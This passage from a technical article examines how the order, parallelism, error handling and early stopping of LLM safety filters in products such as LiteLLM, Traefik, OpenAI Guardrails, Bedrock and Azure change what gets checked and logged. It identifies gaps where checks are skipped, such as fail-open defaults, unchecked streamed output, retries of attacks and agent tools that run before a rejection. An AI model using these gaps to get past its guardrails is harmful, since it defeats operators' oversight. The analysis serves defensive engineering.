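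Even swapping a length limit with masking can change the result. One type of Guardy placeholder is 20 characters long, while the address a@b.com has seven. A 2,040-character message containing this address passes a 2,048-character limit if the length check runs first. If masking runs first, the message grows to 2,053 characters and the same check rejects it. Guardy's documentation recommends masking before both the word list and the length check. That order keeps the address away from later filters, but it also means the word list can't check the address.

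Two filters that both rewrite are harder still to swap. Besanson studied an agent that orders stock. One check replaces a faulty unit price with a trusted one, and another reduces the quantity until the order fits the budget. In an invented example, the agent wants 20 units with a budget of 100, and the data give a price of 4 when the right price is 8. If the price check runs first, the order costs 160, and the budget check cuts it to 12 units for 96. If the budget check runs first, it calculates a cost of 80 and changes nothing. The price check then raises the cost to 160, which is over budget. Besanson compared the two sequences on a grid of 243 cases and found different outcomes in 86.

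Besanson's remedy is to rerun every check on the rewritten action. In a scenario built to provoke the fault, one order appeared to be worth 31.06, under a cap of 35.54, but was worth 40.02 after the correction. A system that checked only the original action would have let it through. With the second round of checks, no executed order broke a rule in 30 simulated runs. A moderation chain could likewise rerun J and B on masked text, but would need to leave out L, which would otherwise count the same message twice.

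Using a fixed order is simpler. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI operators in simulated control rooms, does this for its ten optional guardrails. The check on where a message came from runs first, then the classifier, then the policy check. A lock that forbids suppressing certain alarms runs after an AI adviser, so it still applies when someone overrides the adviser's veto. Besanson argues that when rewriting steps don't commute, their order is part of the operator's policy, and that the operator should record it, track its versions and make it available for audit.

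### A limiter that reads its own counter

Suppose that an account one request short of L's limit of 100 sends a prompt attack and then an ordinary question.

| | L before J | J before L |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | L passes it and raises the count to 100; J rejects it | J rejects it; the count stays at 99 |
| Ordinary question | L rejects it | Both pass it; the count rises to 100 |

Swapping the filters changes the verdict on the question but not on the attack. An engineer who tested the swap on single requests, each with a fresh account, would miss this. Filters whose verdicts depend on the requests they have already seen need to be tested on sequences of requests.

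Separating reads from writes can reduce the problem. Besanson's budget check reads the remaining budget when it judges an action, and the budget falls only when the action goes ahead. If L raised its count only after a request had passed the whole chain, its position relative to J would no longer affect that count. But attacks that J rejects would never count towards the limit, and two requests that arrive together could both read a count of 99 and both pass. Besanson's proof that the second round of checks is safe assumes that such overlaps don't occur.

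### A classifier with random output

When a language model judge serves as a filter, the wording of its reasoning is partly random. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had such a filter regenerate its reasoning for the same content, and the verdict changed for 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

Filters that behave randomly can still be swapped without changing the chance that a message passes. If J passes a given message with probability p and B independently passes it with probability q, the chain passes it with probability p × q in either order, though the verdict may differ from one run to the next. Running the same filter twice does lower the chance of a pass. If B passes a message 90% of the time, B && B passes it 81% of the time. The counters work as before, so the two orders still leave different records when either filter rejects the message.

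Random output also complicates testing. If one filter varies as much as the one Na tested, an engineer who swaps two filters and compares verdicts on 1,000 texts can expect about 25 verdicts to change even when the order has no effect. Running the original order twice would show how much change comes from chance.

### How well short-circuit logic fits

An evaluation tree shows which filters ran and what they returned. Bergstra and Ponse (2008), in *Proposition Algebra with Projective Limits*, describe a version of short-circuit logic with explicit state, which is very close to the filter model. Each condition has one function that returns its truth value in the current state and another that returns the state after the program has evaluated it. Bergstra and Ponse prove that if two expressions are equal under the four if-then-else axioms, both expressions give the same truth value and the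 same final state from any starting state. If the state includes the logs and counters, an engineer who only regroups the filters, or applies any other law of free logic, changes no records.

This guarantee covers few changes, because free logic equates only expressions with identical trees. It can't be used to confirm even a harmless swap of two filters that write nothing. More changes are valid under the more permissive logics, but there a side effect counts only if it can change the truth value of a later condition. Ponse and Staudt (2017), in *An independent axiomatisation for free short-circuit logic*, point out that adding one to a variable and then immediately subtracting one has no observable effect in any context.

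A moderation log doesn't fit this standard. If a service adds a strike and then withdraws it, the strike count returns to its original value, but the log has two new entries that an auditor may need. The auditor reads them after the evaluation has finished, when there are no conditions left to test them. Short-circuit logic is therefore useful for checking whether a code change alters which filters run, but poorly suited to deciding whether the lost records matter.

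The record writer W shows both the strength and the weakness. Bergstra and Ponse define "x and then y", written x ∘ y, as y ◁ x ▷ y, so that y runs whatever x returns. With C for the filters that come before W, an engineer can write:

(W ∘ T) ◁ C ▷ (W ∘ F)

This expression runs C, then runs W whether C passed or rejected the request, and returns C's verdict. It removes the ambiguity about whether W runs after an early rejection. But in static logic W ∘ T equals T and W ∘ F equals F, so the expression simplifies to C, which loses the audit record.

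## When deployed pipelines stop and what they skip

The software that runs the filters determines whether B logs a score for the role-play message about pathogens. Many companies get that software from a supplier. Some use a gateway, a program that sits between the application and the model, calls the filters and acts on their results. Others use a library or the filters built into a cloud service. Suppliers call the filters guardrails, guards, rails or scanners. Their products follow four patterns, which differ in what happens to B when J rejects the message.

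| Pattern | What happens to B when J rejects |
|---|---|
| Sequential stop | B never starts |
| Escalate on suspicion | B runs because J rejected, and B's verdict can overrule J's |
| Parallel with cancellation | B starts at the same time as J, and the program cancels it unless it has already finished |
| Run all, then decide | B finishes and logs its score |

Many products mix these patterns. For example, a product may run all its request checks even after one rejects the request, then skip every response check.

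### Stopping at the first rejection

In the gateway LiteLLM, operators choose the stopping rule themselves. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes an ordered list of steps, each with one filter and two settings, on_pass and on_fail. Each setting takes one of four actions:

- "next" runs the following filter
- "allow" ends the flow and lets the request proceed
- "block" ends the flow and refuses the request
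- "modify_response" returns a custom message, such as a request to remove personal data and try again

To build J && B, an operator sets J to "next" on a pass and "block" on a failure, and B to "allow" on a pass and "block" on a failure. One of LiteLLM's examples uses this arrangement to run a filter that masks personal data, followed by a prompt-attack filter. The pass_data setting forwards the masked text to the next step.

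One wrong setting in such a flow can skip far more checks than a rejection does. If the operator sets J to "allow" on a pass, B never runs, because a pass from J sends the request to the model and a rejection from J blocks it. Users would not notice. LiteLLM has a test tool that would expose the mistake. It runs sample messages through a flow and reports each step's outcome (pass, fail or error), the action taken and the time.

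Other products offer the sequential stop as an option. Protect AI recommends the fail_fast setting in its scanning library, LLM Guard, for live services. The setting ends the scan early instead of waiting for every scanner to finish. The Apache APISIX gateway has a plugin for the Lakera scanning service that can check requests, responses or both. When it checks both, it scans the response only if the request passed.

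### Escalating on suspicion

LiteLLM's fallback flow uses the same settings in reverse. A fast content filter runs first, with "allow" on a pass and "next" on a failure. A stricter filter then checks only what the fast one rejected, and its verdict is final. In short-circuit notation, this is fast || strict, so the request goes through if either filter passes it. The strict filter can correct the fast filter's false positives, but harmful content that the fast filter passes is never checked by the strict one.

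LiteLLM also suggests listing the same filter twice in this way to recover from temporary faults such as timeouts. But on_fail covers rejections as well as faults, so an attack that the filter rejects also gets a second try. If the filter's verdicts are partly random, this raises the attack's chance of getting through. For example, if the filter rejects an attack 90% of the time and the two runs are independent, both runs reject it only 81% of the time, so its chance of getting through rises from 10% to 19%.

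DefenseClaw, a guardrail from Cisco, has a pattern-matching stage with a time budget of 10 milliseconds, which passes its findings to a language model judge with a budget of 1,500 milliseconds. Developers can add a hook, code that the pipeline calls at a fixed point, which reads those findings and can skip the judge. A hook that skipped the judge whenever pattern matching found nothing would be a stop on clearance.

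DefenseClaw also checks for a stored verdict on the same text before running either stage. If it finds one, it can presumably return that verdict without running the filters again. A user who sent the same attack ten times might then produce only one judge result, even though no filter had ended the chain early.

### Cancelling the checks that are still running

Filters that call an outside service are slow, and running them in sequence makes the user wait for each one. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard* describes a gateway component that starts them all together. If three filters take 200, 300 and 150 milliseconds, checking a request that passes all three takes 650 milliseconds in sequence but about 300 in parallel.

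When one guard blocks the request or returns an error, Traefik cancels the guards still running and responds immediately. Guards that have already finished keep their results, but the caller receives only the outcome of the first guard to block or fail. By default, this is HTTP status 403 (forbidden) for a block and 500 (server error) for a failure. Operators can change the response to a block. One of Traefik's examples returns status 200 (success) with a message that the request was flagged, so a count of rejections by status code would miss these blocks.

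Running filters in parallel shortens the wait but still leaves a gap in the records, because a cancelled filter may have done only part of its work. Suppose the example service runs J and B in parallel on the pathogen message. B logs its score at 50 milliseconds, then rejects the message and flags the account at 60. J's speed varies with the load on its server.

| Time J needs to reject | What J leaves | What B leaves |
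|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | A strike | Nothing |
| 55 ms | A strike | A score but no flag |
| 70 ms | Nothing, because B rejects first | A score and a flag |

The user gets a refusal every time, but identical messages leave three different sets of records. In a fixed sequence, the gap is predictable because B never runs after J rejects. Here, the gap depends on timing. The middle row is the hardest to interpret because an investigator would find a high biology score with no flag and might conclude that B's flagging was broken.

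Traefik cancels the calls only on its own side. An outside service that has already received the text may still analyse it, store it and charge for it, so it may produce a verdict that the gateway never reads.

Guardy also cancels its parallel filters after a block. After a "retry" verdict, which is used to get a corrected answer from the model, Guardy lets the filters finish so that it can collect all their reports. If a filter returns an error, Guardy returns the reports it has gathered so far. An operator can put a language model judge in shadow mode, in which Guardy logs the judge's blocks but does not stop the run.

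### Finishing every check before deciding

OpenAI Guardrails, a library that wraps calls to a model, divides its checks into three stages. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, pre-flight checks run before the model starts, input checks run alongside it, and output checks examine what it writes. A rejection, which OpenAI calls a tripwire, raises an exception by default, so a pre-flight rejection prevents the model call and both later stages.

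Within a stage, however, every check finishes. The source code in OpenAI's *Runtime* starts the checks together, up to ten at a time by default, and waits for all of them before raising an exception for a rejection. But according to the comment on the same function, it aborts on the first tripwire and may return only the results up to that point. An auditor who relied on the comment would expect the code to skip verdicts that it actually produces.

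If J and B are in the same stage and both reject the pathogen message, the library logs a warning for each. The application receives only one exception, for whichever filter comes first in the configuration, even if the other finished earlier. OpenAI's *Tripwires* shows that this exception contains the filter's name and stage. To collect the other verdicts, a developer can supply a function that the library calls with each result. The developer can instead turn off the exceptions and receive all the results, but then the application itself must refuse the message.

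OpenAI also advises applications to add a message to the conversation history only after the checks have passed. Otherwise the application would send the blocked message to the model again on every later turn. But a filter that reads the history on the next turn will then have no record of the attempt.

LiteLLM's simple policies, the alternative to its flows, also run every filter in parallel and block if any fails. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock evaluates a request against all the operator's policies in parallel, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If one blocks the request, Bedrock returns a prepared message and discards the model call. It charges for the guardrail evaluation but not for the model.

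By default, Bedrock reports only what a policy detected. In an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, Bedrock blocks a text because of a ban on one kind of financial advice. The usage figures list one unit each for the topic, content, word and sensitive-information policies, so all four evidently ran, but the assessment lists only the topic policy. From the assessment alone, an operator can't tell a policy that found nothing from one that nobody had set up. The FULL setting adds entries for content that a policy checked for but did not detect. According to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, it doesn't cover word filters or custom text patterns, so for those the operator has only the usage figures.

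Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, gives more detail. It runs several classifiers on both the request and the answer. In Microsoft's example response, the request has separate entries for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, profanity and jailbreaks. A category in which nothing was found still has an entry, such as "safe" or "false", so a reader can tell a pass from a missing check. If Azure rejects a request, the caller receives HTTP status 400, and there is no answer for the second round of classifiers to examine. If the application asked for several answers at once, Azure can withhold one and return the others.

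Even on Azure, an entry may be missing because no one requested that check for that call. An application can name a different set of filters in a single call's header, and that set overrides the one the operator assigned to the model.

### When the model starts before the verdict

The model is usually the slowest part of the chain, so some products start it while the request checks are still running. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software offers this as an option called speculative generation. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, if the checks find a request unsafe before the model finishes, the software cancels the model's call. If the model finishes first, the software holds the answer until the checks finish, then discards it if the request is unsafe. The user gets the same refusal either way, but the service has used compute on part of an answer in the first case and a whole answer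 in the second. NVIDIA's example assumes that 2% of requests are unsafe, so the other 98% save time.

The request checks run in sequence by default, but operators can set them to run in parallel. NVIDIA advises against this for filters that rewrite the request, since the result could depend on which filter finishes first. Its guide does not specify whether a rejection by one parallel filter cancels the others. Speculative generation requires an optional engine. If the configuration includes a filter that this engine doesn't support, the software falls back to the standard engine with only a warning, so operators need to confirm that speculative generation is active. A stricter setting prevents the software from starting in that case.

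An agent is a program in which the model can call tools such as email or a database. Starting a chatbot before the input check finishes can waste some computation, but starting an agent that early can do harm that a later rejection can't undo. According to *Guardrails*, a page on OpenAI's Agents SDK for building agents, input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time one of them rejects the request.

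Suppose someone asks an agent to email a customer list to an outside address. The guardrail takes two seconds, and the agent calls its email tool after one. When the guardrail rejects the request, the SDK raises an error and halts the run, but the agent has already sent the list. An operator who looked only at the guardrail's verdict would see a successful block. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the agent wait for the guardrail to finish. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this where starting the agent would be too costly or too risky.

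When several agents work in a chain in the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final output, so guardrails of either kind attached to an agent in the middle never run. Tool guardrails partly cover this gap because they run on every call to a tool the developer has defined. A tool guardrail can skip a single call and let the agent continue, or it can end the run. But tool guardrails do not apply to the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying patches.

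TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes a more cautious approach. The gateway first runs the filters that rewrite the request, one after another. It then starts the model while the remaining request checks run, and cancels the model's run if a check rejects the request. All checks on a tool call must pass before the tool runs. Rejecting a request after the model has started wastes only computation, but rejecting a tool call after the tool has started could be too late to prevent its action.

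### Streamed answers

Whether an output check runs can depend on how the application requests the answer. TrueFoundry's gateway does not apply output guardrails to streaming requests, because the guardrails need the complete text. A developer who turns on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster therefore also turns off the output check on every request, including those that passed every earlier filter.

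Other suppliers keep the check but limit what it can block. Portkey, another gateway, only reports the results of output guardrails on streamed answers, and the application decides whether to retry, hide the text or just log the result. NeMo Guardrails has a setting that sends the text to the user before the output checks run. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* warns that if a check then blocks the answer, the user keeps whatever has already arrived. Azure releases an answer in segments and stops when it detects content that the operator has chosen to filter.

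Traefik does the opposite if an operator sets up any response guards. It holds back the entire answer until it has passed all of them, so the user no longer sees text appear gradually. Guardy falls between the two, checking each chunk of text before releasing it.

### Errors and timeouts

When a filter crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, a service that fails open lets the content through, and one that fails closed blocks it. In terms of McCarthy's logic, failing open replaces "undefined" with true, and failing closed replaces it with false.

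Suppliers choose different defaults for failed checks, sometimes within a single product. LiteLLM's integration with the XecGuard scanner blocks on an error by default, while its Prompt Security integration allows an uploaded file through if the file check times out.

| Product | Default when a filter fails | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Traefik | Closed | Refused with HTTP status 500 |
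| MuleSoft's gateway, calling Bedrock | Closed | Refused with status 503, after 5 seconds in the case of a timeout |
| Apache APISIX, calling Lakera | Closed | Refused |
| LiteLLM, calling XecGuard | Closed | Refused |
| LiteLLM's *Prompt Security* integration, file check | Open | The original file goes through on a timeout |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Open | Continues, with a marker that the check failed |
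| Microsoft's Azure filters | Open | Completes with status 200 and an error in the filter results |

When a pipeline fails open, a normal-looking answer can hide a missing check. If Azure's filters are down or too slow, the request still completes with status 200, the same status a properly filtered answer returns. To detect the missing check, an application must look inside the filter results for the message "The contents are not filtered". OpenAI Guardrails marks a failed check as failed but also records that no tripwire was triggered, so someone who counted only tripwires would count the failed check as a pass. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe". Its strict alternative, "fail-secure", raises an exception when a check fails.

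Failing closed keeps unchecked content out, but it can leave more filters without a verdict. When filters run in sequence, an error in J that counts as a rejection ends the chain before B runs, whereas B still examines the message if the error counts as a pass. Traefik has the same problem when guards run in parallel, because one guard's error cancels the rest. If an outside service goes down and its guard fails within a few milliseconds, the other guards may not finish on any request until the service recovers. In OpenAI's strict mode, an exception inside one check also cancels the other checks in its stage, although an ordinary rejection never does.

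A refusal after an error also gives no information about the content. DefenseClaw returns exactly one verdict for every input, even on an error, and a setting determines whether an error becomes "allow" or "block". The calling program never has to handle a missing verdict, but someone who reads only the verdict can't tell whether a filter found anything. When a scan fails, the developer cdot65's plugin for the Prisma AIRS scanner stores an artificial block of critical severity and labels it "scan-failure", which distinguishes it from a real detection. However, the plugin also records that the scan detected no prompt injection, although no scanner made that finding.

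TrueFoundry lets operators choose separately how to handle violations and guardrail errors. "Enforce" blocks requests in both cases. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through when the guardrail fails. "Audit" only logs. The company suggests starting with Audit, moving to Enforce But Ignore On Error, and using Enforce where strict compliance requires it. In APISIX's Lakera plugin, the log-only mode covers only violations. An operator using it to test the scanner will let flagged requests through but, by default, will still refuse requests when Lakera is unreachable, including harmless ones.

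OpenAI recommends failing closed for agents with access to sensitive systems. For authorised cybersecurity work, it advises checking each sensitive tool call before it runs, recording the decision and outcome, and denying the action if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable.

### The products compared

| Product | Pattern | What a rejection skips or cancels | What the caller or operator learns |
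|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM flow | Sequential stop or escalation, as the operator chooses | Later steps, if the action is "block" | The test tool lists each step's outcome, action and time |
| Cisco's DefenseClaw | Pattern matching, then a judge that a hook can skip | Depends on the hook | One verdict per input, and timing for each stage |
| Traefik Parallel LLM Guard | Parallel with cancellation | Guards still running, and the model | The first block or error |
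| Guardy, slow phase | Parallel with cancellation | Filters still running | The reports collected so far |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Run all within a stage, stop between stages | Later stages | One exception; all results on request |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks alongside the agent by default | The rest of the run, but not tool calls already made | An error for the guardrail that tripped |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Sequence by default, parallel optional | The model's call or its finished answer | A refusal message |
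| TrueFoundry | Request checks alongside the model, tool checks before the tool | The model's call, or the tool call | A trace with a timed entry for each guardrail that ran |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Policies in parallel | The model's call | Detected content only, unless the operator asks for more |
| Microsoft Azure filters | Several classifiers on request and answer | The answer, and so the checks on it | A result for each category |

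## What stopping early saves and how it distorts the counts

The computing time a service saves by stopping early depends on the order of its filters, how often each one ends the chain, and whether a rejection or a clearance ends it.

### The cheapest order

Give each filter a cost c, such as milliseconds of processor time, and let it reject a request with probability p, independently of the others. The first filter always runs. The second runs only if the first passes the request, which has probability 1 − p₁, and the third only if both pass it. The expected cost per request is

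c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)c₃ + …

This sum is smallest when the filters run in ascending order of c/p. The proof swaps neighbours. Take two adjacent filters, i and j, and let S be the probability that a request gets as far as the first of them. The pair adds one of these amounts to the total:

- i before j: S(cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ)
- j before i: S(cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves S(pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ), which is negative exactly when cᵢ/pᵢ is less than cⱼ/pⱼ. The swap doesn't change any other filter's cost. Earlier filters have already run, and a request reaches later ones only if it passes both i and j, which has the same probability in either order. Any chain that isn't in ascending order of c/p has two neighbouring filters out of order, and swapping them lowers the total cost. Repeated swaps end at the ascending order, so no other order costs less. A filter that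 never rejects a request has p = 0 and goes last.

The ratio c/p is the average time a filter takes per rejection. If J takes 1 ms and rejects 2% of requests, it takes 50 ms per rejection. If B takes 20 ms and rejects 5%, it takes 400 ms per rejection. J should therefore run first, although B rejects more than twice as many requests.

| Arrangement | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| J, then B | 1 + 0.98 × 20 = 20.6 ms |
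| B, then J | 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 20.95 ms |
| Both always run | 21 ms |

With only two filters, the result holds even if their rejections aren't independent, because the first filter's rejection rate is the only one that affects the total time. With three or more, overlap matters. Suppose the pipeline has a second prompt-attack classifier, K, which takes 5 ms and rejects exactly the same 2% of requests as J. Its ratio is 250, so the rule places it between J and B, for a total of 25.5 ms. But K rejects nothing that J has passed, so running it before B never saves a run of B. Moving K to the end reduces the total to about 25.3 ms. When filters overlap, an engineer has to use each filter's rejection rate on the requests that reach it, and that rate changes with the order.

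The rule also assumes that the engineer can run the filters in any order. A filter that masks personal data, for instance, may have to stay where it is, regardless of its ratio.

### Why stopping on rejection saves little

Running J first saves 0.4 ms out of 21, or about 2%. The saving is small because most requests are harmless and have to go through every filter. In this example, 93.1% of requests pass both filters, so even if rejected requests took no time, the saving could not exceed 6.9%, the share of requests that the chain rejects.

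Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. At that rate, stopping on rejection could save at most 1/2,000 of the compute used for filtering.

Refusing a request before the model starts saves much more time. If M takes 5,000 ms to write an answer and the filters reject 6.9% of requests, the service avoids an average of 345 ms of model time per request. Full evaluation would save the same model time, as long as the service waited for the verdicts before starting M, so this saving is not a reason to skip B. Running B after J has rejected adds 20 ms on 2% of requests, or 0.4 ms on average, as before.

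If someone floods the service with automated jailbreaks, however, and J rejects 90% of all requests, the average processing time with J first falls to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 ms. Running both filters on every request would still take 21 ms, seven times as long, when the service may be short of capacity.

### Stopping on clearance

Most traffic is harmless, so a fast filter that can clear requests saves far more time than one that can only reject them. If a fast classifier takes time c₁ and sends a share e of requests to a slower filter that takes c₂, the average time per request is c₁ + e × c₂. For example, putting a 1 ms classifier in front of the 20 ms B and sending on 10% of requests cuts the average by 85%, from 20 ms to 3 ms. The cascade saves time whenever c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂. The ordering rule also applies, with the probability of clearing a request replacing the probability of rejecting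 it.

Cunningham and colleagues built their final system in steps. The oldest version had one classifier for the request and another for the response. They replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from earlier tests. This produced many false alarms, but a false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the larger classifier instead of causing a refusal.

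About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of that saving came from the cascade. Updating the larger classifier cut compute threefold, and adding the first stage roughly halved what was left. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all traffic, so any large further saving had to come from a lighter first stage, such as a linear probe.

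| System | Compute, relative to the oldest version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

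The evidence on cost is much stronger than the evidence on robustness. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the rate found for the two-classifier cascade, testers would have expected about 1.7 of these in 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one, which is weak evidence about which system is better. The rewards and questions also changed between tests, and expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade. The safest reading is that stopping on clearance made the system much cheaper with no visible loss of robustness.

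When the probe sends an exchange to the larger classifier, the final system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. Positive scores indicate harm. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2. With a threshold of zero, the system would refuse the exchange, even though the classifier alone would have let it through. The system doesn't average the scores when the probe clears an exchange.

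The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds to screen prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe clears every prompt with a score at or below the lower threshold and rejects every prompt at or above the upper one. A language model decides the rest, so it never processes the clearest attacks or the most obviously harmless prompts.

When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. This error rate is weighted to count false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. At another setting, the cascade still beat Flash while using about one-fiftieth of its computation, which implies that Flash received only about 2% of prompts, assuming they were of typical length. A cascade can beat its stronger filter if the probe confidently and correctly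 classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

A probe can also be wrong with high confidence. The Gemini team found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and that its methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A cascade that passes on only uncertain cases gives no protection against an attack that the first filter scores as clearly harmless.

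The first filter also has to be a good deal cheaper than the second. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, present small encoders, models that score a text in a single pass without writing anything. Their fastest takes 19 ms per request on one high-end graphics processor. They propose sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger moderator. How much that saves depends on the moderator:

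| Second filter | Its time per request | Average if the encoder sends on 20% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 744 ms | 168 ms | 77% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion parameters | 51 ms | 29 ms | 43% |

The times come from Minko and colleagues, and the 20% is an assumption. With YuFeng-XGuard, the cascade would save no time if the encoder passed on more than about 63% of requests.

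The quality measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags). The best encoder averaged 76.9 out of 100 over five tests, against 86.4 for YuFeng-XGuard. The gap varied by test. On harmful requests in the Aegis 2.0 test set, the two smallest encoders each scored 80.2 and WildGuard scored 81.5. On model responses in PolyGuard, a multilingual set, the best encoder scored 58.9 and YuFeng-XGuard scored 79.2. An operator who passes on the same share of every kind of item for further checking would therefore pass on too many English requests and too few responses in other languages.

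A more accurate first filter can pass less traffic to the second. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models and measured how often each probe ranked a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order. For true and false statements, the error fell from 18% on a model with half a billion parameters to 5.6% on one with 72 billion. Each new model needs its own probe, so a model release can change how much traffic reaches the second filter, and therefore how many scores that filter logs, even if users behave as before.

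### Misses and false alarms

Let two filters miss harmful content with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and raise false alarms on harmless content with probabilities a₁ and a₂. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if any filter rejects | m₁m₂ | a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂ |
| Reject only if both flag | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ | a₁a₂ |

The first rule describes J && B, and the second describes a simple cascade. With miss rates of 10% and 20% and false alarm rates of 1% and 2%, the rules give very different systems:

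| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, greatest overlap | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter rejects | 2% | 10% | 2.98% | 2% |
| Both must flag | 28% | 20% | 0.02% | 1% |

"Greatest overlap" means the filter with fewer errors never errs alone. The other filter also misses everything the 10% filter misses, so under the first rule the second filter adds no protection. Under the second rule, overlap reduces misses but removes most of the reduction in false alarms.

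Between these extremes, the chance that both filters miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0.5, the example gives 2% + 6% = 8%. A designer who assumed independence would expect a quarter of the true number of misses. Some correlation is likely, because a message in an obscure code is hard for any classifier to read. Attackers make it worse by searching for messages that get past every filter at once, so figures from random test messages may be too hopeful.

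Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's ranking agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's score with the separate classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, which takes more computation. The researchers chose the weights using the test exchanges, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did almost as well. A filter that uses the model's internal signals seems to make different mistakes from one that uses only the text.

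These formulas do not depend on whether the second filter runs. As long as the filters have no side effects and always return a verdict, skipping the second filter changes no decision under either rule. When a cascade makes worse decisions than its larger filter would alone, the cause is the rule that makes the first filter's clearance final. Under that rule, running the larger filter on everything would not help, because its verdict on cleared content would not count.

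### A million requests, counted twice

In a hypothetical month, the example service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are prompt attacks and 2,000 seek help with biological harm. The two groups share 1,500 requests, such as the role-play message about pathogens. J and B make no mistakes in this example.

| | J first | B first | Both always run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections by J | 10,000 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
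| Rejections by B | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests rejected | 10,500 | 10,500 | 10,500 |

All three arrangements refuse the same 10,500 requests. But if the service publishes its rejections by category, it reports 500 biology cases (4.8% of rejections) when J runs first and 2,000 (19%) when B runs first. Moving B ahead of J to save a fraction of a millisecond would therefore make attempts to misuse biology appear to quadruple.

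With early stopping, the category counts add up exactly to the number of requests rejected, because each request has only one recorded reason. Under full evaluation they add up to 12,000, because 1,500 requests count twice. The exact match under early stopping is therefore not a sign of more careful bookkeeping.

With J first, the logs also hide the connection between the two kinds of misuse. In this example, three-quarters of biology requests come inside a prompt attack, and 15% of prompt attacks concern biology, compared with 0.05% of other requests. But the logs contain no request rejected by both filters. An analyst who counted the missing verdicts as passes would wrongly conclude that biology requests never come inside prompt attacks.

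Even with a fixed order, the trend is unreliable. If another 400 of the 2,000 biology requests arrive inside a prompt attack next month, B's count falls from 500 to 100, although the total hasn't changed. Improving J also lowers B's count. If J catches only 80% of the 1,500 disguised biology requests, B catches the other 300 and reports 800 in all. If engineers then raise J's rate to 95%, B reports 575. This 28% drop comes entirely from the change to J, but it could be mistaken for a decline in biological misuse.

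No one can tell from the logs alone how large the error is. With J first, the logs show 500 biology cases and 10,000 requests that never reached B. Any number of those 10,000 could concern biology, so the true total is between 500 and 10,500. To narrow the range, someone has to examine at least a sample of the requests J rejected.

### When a verdict decides what anyone checks

Statisticians speak of selective labels when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A common example is bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant it released later committed a crime, but not whether one it kept in jail would have. Courts don't choose whom to release at random, so the record of released defendants is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved.

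J has the same effect on a moderation chain. When it rejects a message, M never answers, so nobody learns whether the answer would have been harmful, harmless or a refusal. This makes J's wrongful rejections harder to detect than the attacks it misses. B or O may still catch an attack that J passes, but if J rejects a novelist's harmless question, the log counts it as a successful block unless the novelist complains.

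Stopping early causes verification bias when someone estimates a filter's accuracy. The term comes from medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a suspicious scan. Few patients with clear scans get biopsies, so doctors seldom discover the tumours that the scans missed, and scanning seems more sensitive than it is.

In a hypothetical cascade that handles 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, a fast classifier flags 1,000, including 70 of the harmful ones. A judge that never errs reads everything flagged. It finds those 70 and no others, so the classifier's recall appears to be 100%. The operator then has the judge read a random tenth of the cleared requests as well, and it finds three more harmful ones. The classifier has now caught 70 of 73 known cases, or 96%. Because the judge read only a tenth of the cleared requests, each of the three should count as ten, which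 makes it 70 of 100 and gives the true recall of 70%.

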